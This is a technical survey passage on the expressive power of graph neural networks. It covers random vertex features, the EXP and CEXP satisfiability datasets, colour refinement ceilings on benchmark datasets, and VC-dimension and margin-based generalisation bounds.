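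Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (July 2026) extended universality to directed graphs of a fixed size with real-valued features on vertices and edges in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*. The target function need not be continuous. If it has at least two continuous derivatives and the features lie between 0 and 1, Gonon and colleagues also bound the number of layers and non-zero weights needed for a given accuracy. They suggest averaging over several draws of the random features, which preserves universality and may reduce overfitting to particular draws.

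### How the EXP formulas are built

Abboud and colleagues built the EXP dataset to test whether training finds suitable weights. Each graph encodes a logical formula, and the task is to predict whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that its variables can be set to true or false in a way that makes it true. Each variable $x$ has two vertices joined by an edge, one for $x$ and one for "not $x$". Each clause, such as "not $x$ or $y$", has a vertex joined to the vertices of its parts.

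The core of each formula has $2n$ variables $x_0, \dots, x_{2n-1}$, where $n$ is 2, 3 or 4. The clause "not $x_0$ or $x_1$" means $x_0$ implies $x_1$. In the unsatisfiable core, $2n$ such implications form one ring, so all variables must be equal. In the satisfiable core they form two rings of $n$, so only the variables within each half must be equal. Both cores also require $x_i$ and $x_{2n-1-i}$ to differ, which is impossible with one ring but possible with two, because one half can be true and the other false. For $n = 3$, the implications form one ring of six or two rings of three, much like the hexagon and the two triangles.

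In both cores, every variable vertex has one neighbour of its own type and two clause neighbours, and every clause has two variable neighbours. Colour refinement therefore cannot distinguish the cores, but 2-FWL can. Abboud and colleagues then add the same random satisfiable formula to both graphs in a pair, as a separate component.

The dataset has 600 pairs of graphs but only three different pairs of cores, with 16, 24 or 32 vertices per core. Since the core alone determines the answer, a network can score 100% by recognising a few small graphs, without solving any formula. The test graphs contain the same cores as the training graphs, so EXP does not measure whether a network can handle new cores.

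### Accuracy and training time

The table gives the average test accuracy over ten splits of the data.

| Network | Accuracy on EXP |
|---|---|
| Message passing, no random features | 50% |
| PPGN (matrix products on pairs) | 50% |
| Network on connected triples | 50% |
| Message passing, random features | 96.6% to 98.0% |
| Network on all triples | 99.7% |

The range for random features covers four distributions of the random numbers. The network on connected triples fails because the cores differ only in triples that are not connected. Random features also worked better here than PPGN, a deterministic design that is expressive enough in theory. Abboud and colleagues attribute PPGN's failure to training.

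The networks with random features learned more slowly, however, needing more than 100 epochs (passes through the training data), while the network on all triples needed about 10. They have to learn to use the random numbers to detect structure and then to ignore their particular values. Each epoch requires less computation, though. For a graph with 50 vertices, the states contain 3,200 numbers with random features and 1,254,400 in the network on triples, so the extra epochs need not mean more computation in total.

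Results on a second dataset, CEXP, show why it helps to randomise only some of the features. In half of its 600 pairs, Abboud and colleagues replaced the satisfiable graph with a copy of the unsatisfiable one plus a few edges that make the formula satisfiable. Colour refinement can detect this change. When all 64 entries of the starting states were random, the states no longer distinguished variables from clauses. The network's accuracy stayed below 60% on the modified pairs and reached 91% on the others. With half of the entries random, it reached 100% on both. Networks with 12.5% or 87.5% random entries also did far better than the fully random one.

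All the randomised networks learned slowly on CEXP. Their accuracy stayed near 55% for the first 100 epochs and converged after about 200, whereas the network on triples passed 90% within 25. With a quarter of the data, the slow phase lasted about 500 epochs.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. On EXP, replacing the non-linear function ELU with the hyperbolic tangent lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 96.0% for normally distributed random numbers. For the normal distribution scaled by the Xavier rule, a common way to set starting weights, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 63.0%, with a standard deviation of 21 points across splits. Random features achieve universality with little memory, but these experiments do not show that training reliably exploits it.

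### Why random numbers require more data

To a network that has not learned to ignore the particular numbers, one graph with two different draws looks like two different graphs. Xiyuan Wang and Muhan Zhang (2025), in *Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally*, derive an upper bound on the number of training examples needed, of the order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(N_G\, N_Z \ln N_Y + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

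Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. $N_G$, $N_Z$ and $N_Y$ are covering numbers, which count the points needed for every graph, every draw of the random numbers and every label, respectively, to be close to one of them. Without random features, $N_Z$ is 1. With 20 vertices, one random number between 0 and 1 per vertex, and a tolerance of 0.1 for each number, $N_Z$ is $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. The bound is an upper limit, so it does not prove that training needs this much data.

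Wang and Zhang reduce $N_Z$ with a network whose output stays the same when the columns of $R$ are reordered. They calculate that with $C$ random numbers per vertex, this reduces $N_Z$ by a factor of $C!$, which is 40,320 for $C = 8$. But in the example above, each additional column multiplies $N_Z$ by $5^{20}$, so the reduction is small by comparison. They still report consistent gains over ordinary message passing on several kinds of task.

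Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks*, use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which an architecture can produce every combination of yes and no labels. If the networks are large enough and all vertices have different identifiers, it equals the number of non-isomorphic graphs after the identifiers are attached. For graphs with six vertices, the numbers are:

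| Identifiers | Different inputs |
|---|---|
| One fixed numbering for each graph | 156 |
| The numbers 1 to 6 in random order | 32,768 |
| Random values from a set of 100 | about 46 trillion |

Drawing new random numbers in every epoch should help, because the network then trains on the same graph with many different identifiers. But for larger graphs, training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible assignments, and Pellizzoni and colleagues leave the theory of this case open.

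In their experiments on graphs in which every vertex has degree 3, networks with randomly ordered identifiers learned to detect triangles with 100% accuracy on the training graphs but only 59.8% on the test graphs. On NCI1, a collection of molecules, adding random features lowered the test accuracy of a five-layer network from 83.8% to 67.1%, while its training accuracy was about 100%. Sato and colleagues had found no such loss on NCI1, where GIN scored 0.876 with random features and 0.870 without. The two papers used different networks, scores and evaluation methods, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

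### Individualisation without random features

Giving vertices distinguishing labels is called individualisation, and the labels need not be random numbers. Pellizzoni and colleagues order the vertices with an algorithm by Gottfried Tinhofer, which alternates colour refinement with recolouring a single vertex, as practical isomorphism programs do. For every graph that colour refinement can identify, the labelled graph is always the same up to isomorphism, so the VC dimension does not grow. A weaker version labels only the vertices that still share a colour after a few rounds. In most molecules it labels few atoms, and its test accuracy on NCI1 was 81.9%.

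Identifiers can also replace depth. Once all vertices have different labels, one round of message passing is enough for universality, because each vertex collects its neighbours' labels and the readout then receives the whole graph. Pellizzoni and colleagues tested this on molecules and peptides that colour refinement needs at least six rounds to separate. A one-layer network with Tinhofer's labels learned to separate them faster and more steadily than a six-layer network without labels, which did not come close to 100% accuracy within 1,000 epochs.

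Full invariance requires trying every choice of vertex. Soeteman and ten Cate (2025), in *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization*, do this recursively. A network of depth 0 is ordinary message passing. A network of depth $d$ marks each vertex in turn, runs a network of depth $d-1$ on the marked graph, and adds the marked vertex's final state to that vertex's features, which a last round of message passing then uses. Common types of subgraph network are special cases of depth 1.

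On graphs of bounded degree, the power of these networks to separate vertices matches that of graded hybrid logic. This logic can count neighbours and give the current vertex a name. For example, the formula

$$\downarrow x.\ \Diamond\Diamond\Diamond x$$

names the current vertex $x$ and states that some walk of three steps leads back to it. It is true at every vertex of a triangle and false at every vertex of the hexagon, so it expresses the same test as the random numbers. A network of depth $d$ corresponds to formulas with up to $d$ names nested inside one another, and depth $n$ is enough to separate all non-isomorphic graphs with $n$ vertices.

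A network of depth $d$ must process about $n^d$ marked graphs, or 2,500 for 50 vertices and depth 2. It can process them one at a time, so it needs to store only about 150 vertex states at once, compared with 19,600 states for a network on all triples. In Soeteman and ten Cate's experiments, networks of depth 2 distinguished strongly regular graphs that 3-WL cannot.

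## Ordinary datasets: how often the colour-refinement limit matters

In 1980, László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved that colour refinement identifies almost all graphs. Their theorem concerns random graphs on $n$ vertices in which each possible edge has probability 1/2.

Three rounds of colour refinement are enough to identify almost every $n$-vertex graph. The first round colours each vertex by its degree. In almost all graphs, the roughly $3\log_2 n$ vertices of highest degree all have different degrees, so each gets its own colour. The second round records which of these vertices every other vertex is adjacent to. Two given vertices have the same adjacencies with probability about $2^{-3\log_2 n} = n^{-3}$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs of vertices, so the probability that any two still share a colour is at most about $1/(2n)$. Once every vertex has its own colour, the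 third round lists each vertex's neighbours individually, which describes the whole graph.

Ordinary graphs often lack the widely varying degrees on which this argument depends. In a random graph with 1,000 vertices, the degrees have a mean of about 500 and a standard deviation of about 16. In a molecule, a carbon atom has at most four neighbours, so many atoms share a degree. Molecules also contain repeated and symmetrical parts, and colour refinement cannot tell some molecules apart, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. However, many datasets include vertex features, which the theorem does not use and which make graphs easier to tell apart. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, point out that benchmark datasets do not consist of random graphs, so the theorem does not settle how colour refinement performs on them.

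### Counts on benchmark datasets

In *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, Zopf (2022) ran colour refinement on 11 standard datasets. A graph counts as identified if no other graph in the dataset has the same colour counts. The percentages of identified graphs leave out graphs with an exact copy in the dataset, since no test can tell copies apart.

Zopf also computed an upper limit on a message-passing network's accuracy for each dataset. The network must make the same prediction for all graphs with the same colour counts, so it can do no better than predict the most common label in each such group.

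| Dataset | Graphs | Identified after 1 round | Identified after 3 rounds | Ceiling after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 compounds | 32.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 compounds | 94.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ENZYMES | 600 proteins | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 proteins | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| COLLAB | 5,000 research collaborations | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 film collaborations | 100% | 100% | 88.6% |
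| IMDB-M | 1,500 film collaborations | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| REDDIT-B | 2,000 discussion threads | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other three datasets had similar ceilings, all at least 99.9%. In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) credit a 2020 survey of graph kernels with the same observation, so Zopf's count may not have been the first.

Colour refinement does not cause the low ceilings for film collaborations. Subramonian and colleagues found that the 1,500 graphs in IMDB-M fall into only 387 isomorphism classes, and that graphs in the same class often have different labels. They recomputed the ceilings with a perfect isomorphism test and got the same 88.6% and 63.3%, so no deterministic invariant network can exceed these figures, however expressive it is.

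Vertex features mainly reduce the number of rounds needed. The table shows Zopf's ceilings for NCI1 with and without atom types.

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With atom types | 91.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Without atom types | 63.7% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

Even with no rounds of colour refinement, the atom types give the number of atoms of each kind. Without atom types, only the total number of atoms is known. After three rounds, removing the features lowers the ceiling by 0.4 points on NCI1, 2.2 on PROTEINS and 3.2 on MUTAG.

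Results are similar for tasks on single vertices. In the citation network Cora, Subramonian and colleagues found 2,693 different kinds of vertex among the 2,708 papers; the other 15 papers were duplicates. One round of colour refinement separated all the kinds. In PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers, one round gave every paper its own colour.

These counts depend on the collection, because adding molecules can create new collisions. Decalin, for example, counts as identified in any dataset without bicyclopentyl or another molecule with the same colour counts. The ceilings are calculated with every graph's label already known, so they do not predict accuracy on new graphs. Even on known graphs, a trained network may fall short of the ceiling. On REDDIT-M-5K, a collection of 4,999 threads with a ceiling of 100%, a one-layer GIN fitted only 57.3% of the labels.

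Zopf concludes that networks more expressive than colour refinement are unnecessary for good performance, and that their better results probably have other causes. The counts show that the limit rarely prevents a network from fitting these datasets. But a network that can separate every graph in a dataset may only be able to represent a chemical rule by memorising which molecules satisfy it. The same rule could be easier to learn with a different architecture.

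### Newer datasets and simpler baselines

In May 2026, *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* compared several ways of describing a graph on 26 datasets. The simplest adds up the vertex features and ignores the edges. Another imitates message passing without any trained weights, by joining the sums

$$\sum_{v} (A^i X)_v \quad \text{for } i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

into one vector. Colour refinement limits this description too. The study then added invariants such as the graph radius to each description, and used XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to make the predictions.

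Wherever the invariants improved on the message-passing description, they improved on the simple feature sums by more, so message passing had already captured part of the useful structure. On the molecular datasets BBBP and PCQM4Mv2, message passing improved on the feature sums, but the invariants added almost nothing. On BACE, another molecular dataset, the feature sums alone did as well as everything combined.

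The study also found that four of the invariants separate the same 292 BREC pairs as the full set but improve predictions less on the ordinary datasets. The remaining invariants therefore helped for some reason other than separating more BREC pairs.

Molecular datasets also differ from one another. The study matched molecules from pairs of datasets on their number of atoms, number of bonds and spread of degrees. XGBoost could still use the remaining structure to identify which dataset a molecule came from with 58% to 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A count on one molecular dataset may therefore not hold for another.

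*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) criticises the older collections as mostly small and molecular, and introduces datasets from other fields. One task is to predict how much engagement a user of the social network Bluesky will receive. On the graph of who quoted whom, a network that ignores the edges had a mean absolute error of 0.784, compared with 0.737 for an improved version of GIN. For replies, the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.18 for the first network and 0.36 for the second. The edges clearly matter here, and a message-passing network can use them.

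### Do ring features help because they separate more molecules?

Many papers report that information about rings improves molecular predictions. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* cites the results of GSN, the network that uses pattern counts as features, and notes that the reason for the improvement is unclear. The paper tests a classifier that works directly on colour counts. In an extended version of the classifier, the starting colour of a vertex also records whether it lies on cycles of certain lengths. The table shows test accuracy, with standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points.

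| Dataset | Colour counts only | With cycles of length 3 and 4 | With cycles of length 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTC, male rats | 54.2% | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| PTC, female mice | 55.7% | 56.3% | 57.2% |
| MUTAG | 83.7% | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| ENZYMES | 34.1% | 40.6% | 38.7% |
| PROTEINS | 68.1% | 65.2% | 64.9% |

The changes on the three collections of small molecules are too small to support a firm conclusion. ENZYMES shows a clear gain of up to 6.5 points, but one round of colour refinement already identifies every graph in that dataset that has no exact copy, so the gain must come from a more useful description of the graphs. PROTEINS is equally easy for colour refinement, and the same features reduced accuracy there.

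Maskey and colleagues ran a more controlled test on random graphs. They trained networks to predict whether the total number of cycles of length 3 and 4 in each graph was above or below the median. All networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training graphs, so each was expressive enough to fit the labels.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| Message passing, cycles of length 3 as input | 86.6% |
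| Message passing, cycles up to length 4 as input | 97.9% |
| Message passing, cycles up to length 7 as input | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local 2-WL network | 85.4% |
| Local 2-FWL network | 84.5% |

The local 2-FWL network is the most expressive in the table and can in theory count these cycles, but it did no better than plain message passing. Supplying the right counts raised accuracy by 13 points. The test favours supplying counts because the label is a simple function of them, but the results still show that a network able to compute a feature will not necessarily learn to do so in training.

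Some molecular benchmarks have a similar bias. In ZINC, a widely used collection of drug-like molecules, the target is a solubility score that includes a penalty for large rings, so a ring count helps predict it. According to the May 2026 study, invariants alone predict the ZINC target poorly but can still add information to message-passing features.

On QM9, adding invariants to the feature sums or to message passing brought especially large gains. The combination did better on most properties than a network with homomorphism counts, but worse than EquiformerV2, which also uses the atoms' positions in space. The study reports a difference of a factor of about 100 between the last two. A complete isomorphism test distinguishes any two molecules with different graphs, but it doesn't supply bond lengths or angles. For these quantum-mechanical properties, the missing geometry probably matters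 much more than the limited ability to distinguish graphs.

Together, these experiments suggest that ring features help because they suit the task. They do not rule out that separating power also helps on a dataset where colour refinement often fails.

### Why more separating power can raise or lower test error

Statistical learning theory bounds how far the error on new data can exceed the training error. One such bound uses the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs that an architecture can label in every possible way. With $N$ training graphs and probability at least $1-\delta$,

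$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023), in *WL meet VC*, determined $D$ for message-passing networks with $L$ layers and unlimited width. On graphs with at most $n$ vertices and $d$ yes-or-no features per vertex,

$$D = m_{n,d,L},$$

where $m_{n,d,L}$ is the largest number of such graphs that colour refinement can tell apart in $L$ rounds. $D$ cannot be larger, because giving two graphs opposite labels requires a network that distinguishes them. It cannot be smaller either, because a wide enough network can compute the colour counts and then give each combination of counts any label. The same reasoning applies to stronger tests, so more separating power means a larger $D$ and a weaker guarantee.

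The guarantee is very weak. Colour refinement distinguishes more than 11.6 million connected graphs with ten vertices, even without features, so with enough layers $D$ is at least that large. For a dataset the size of NCI1, the bound on the error is then far above 1. If the graphs can have any size, $D$ is infinite. *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves this even for networks with one layer and one parameter.

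For ReLU networks of limited width, Morris and colleagues prove a bound of order $LP\log(uP)$, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $u$ is the largest number of colours in any one graph. This bound depends on the graph structure only through the logarithm.

Their experiments show why a larger $D$ need not mean worse predictions. On NCI1, adding layers lets the network distinguish more graphs:

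| Layers | Graphs told apart | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,889 | 74.5% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 3,906 | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 4,027 | 98.3% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 4,039 | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 4,039 | 99.8% | 84.1% |

The gap between training and test accuracy grows from about 7 points to about 18 and then levels off, roughly following the number of distinguishable graphs. Test accuracy still rises throughout because the training error falls by more than the gap grows. Extra layers also add parameters and let information travel further, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating power.

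On MCF-7, another collection of compounds, the number of distinguishable graphs more than doubled, from 11,533 to 27,059, but training and test accuracy both stayed near 92%. Even with five layers, the best test accuracy on NCI1 is about 16 points below the 99.8% ceiling, so the limit of colour refinement explains almost none of the shortfall.

*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* replaces the number of distinguishable graphs with a geometric quantity. Each graph becomes a vector of colour counts, and a flat boundary separates the two classes. The margin $\lambda$ is half the smallest distance between the two classes, or more exactly between their convex hulls. If all the vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$, the corresponding VC dimension is

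$$\Theta\left(\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2}\right),$$

meaning that it is proportional to $r^2/\lambda^2$ up to constant factors, provided that the graphs are large enough. The number of colours does not appear. Greater separating power helps if it moves the classes apart, and hurts if it reduces the margin.

Extra features increase the margin between the two triangles and the hexagon. Without them, the two graphs have the same vector, so the margin is 0. If the starting colours record which vertices lie in a triangle, the graphs share no colours, and their vectors, scaled to length 1, are $\sqrt2$ apart.

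For the opposite effect, suppose one graph has two white and two red vertices, and another has two white and two blue. Their scaled vectors are 1 apart:

$$\frac{(2,2,0)}{\sqrt8} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(2,0,2)}{\sqrt8}.$$

Now let an additional feature give the two red vertices different colours, and likewise the two blue ones. The vectors become

$$\frac{(2,1,1,0,0)}{\sqrt6} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(2,0,0,1,1)}{\sqrt6},$$

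which are only 0.82 apart. The finer colours break up what distinguished the graphs, while the white vertices they share now carry more weight. If the rest of the dataset keeps $r$ at 1, and these two graphs determine the margin, $r^2/\lambda^2$ rises from 4 to 6.

The paper also constructs datasets in which one round of colour refinement separates every pair of graphs. A message-passing network still scored only 48% to 49% on test graphs, about the same as guessing between two labels. Marking the vertices that lie in one suitable pattern raised this to 100%. The margin predicts test accuracy less reliably on ordinary data. For ENZYMES, adding cycles of length 3 and 4 raised test accuracy by 6.5 points, while the measured margin fell slightly, from 0.023 to 0.020. The classifier did not fit all the training labels in either case, so the theory for separable classes does not strictly apply.

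Maskey and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how similar the test graphs are to the training graphs. Besides a term for the size of the network, it contains

$$\xi = \max_{G \text{ in test set}}\ \min_{H \text{ in training set}} d(G,H),$$

the distance from the most isolated test graph to its nearest training graph. The distance $d$ compares the tree-shaped neighbourhoods that colour refinement sees, including any pattern counts in the features. Adding patterns can only increase $\xi$. If the labels depend on short cycles, counting those cycles is worthwhile, but counting many other patterns makes graphs with the same label look less alike.

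On three real datasets, accuracy did fall as test graphs became more distant from the training set. The bound on the error rate is about $10^4$, compared with $10^{16}$ for an earlier one. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so neither bound limits it, and Maskey and colleagues describe theirs as a qualitative guide.

### Is graph isomorphism the right yardstick?

The argument for isomorphism tests is that the limit they set is certain, since no amount of data or training lets a message-passing network distinguish graphs that colour refinement cannot. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024), a work on molecular prediction, calls colour refinement a natural benchmark that efficiently separates a large number of graphs, despite known counterexamples. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026)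 also gives the tests a role in statistics. For predictions about whole graphs, it equates the expressive part of an architecture's inductive bias with the set of graphs the architecture can distinguish with the best choice of parameters.

Subramonian and colleagues object that the tests ignore similarity. Removing one edge from a hexagon gives a path, which colour refinement distinguishes from the hexagon. Turning two triangles into a hexagon takes four edits, removing two edges and adding two, yet colour refinement cannot tell them apart. The test is therefore misleading for tasks such as predicting how many edits separate two graphs, though they consider it appropriate for counting small patterns. They also surveyed 18 practitioners, who disagreed on what expressive power should mean. Ten thought that it includes giving similar graphs similar representations, and eight did not.

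The 2024 position paper *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* argues that the usual results on expressive power are too coarse, and calls for a theory that studies expressive power together with training and generalisation. The May 2026 study of invariants goes further and questions whether expressive power should be a main goal of network design.

Subramonian and colleagues also offer an alternative reading of their counts, which is that researchers need harder benchmarks if colour refinement solves the available ones. A 2025 position paper by Maya Bechler-Speicher and colleagues warned that graph learning would lose relevance because of poor benchmarks. If the benchmarks are the problem, the high ceilings partly reflect which graphs researchers chose to collect, and networks with more separating power might be more useful on other problems.

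Vasileiou, Cervino and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs*, consider isomorphism tests and logic suitable for questions about discrete structure, such as whether a network can detect a pattern. They instead recommend spectral methods, which use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of matrices such as $A$, for studying over-smoothing, bottlenecks in the flow of information, and stability under small changes to the graph.

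Much of the disagreement is about what an architecture's high position in the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy says about its usefulness. The tests are a sound way to rule out an architecture for a given task, and it takes little compute to run colour refinement on a dataset and find the highest accuracy that a network limited by it could reach. The datasets measured so far give little support for using the tests to rank architectures by expected accuracy.
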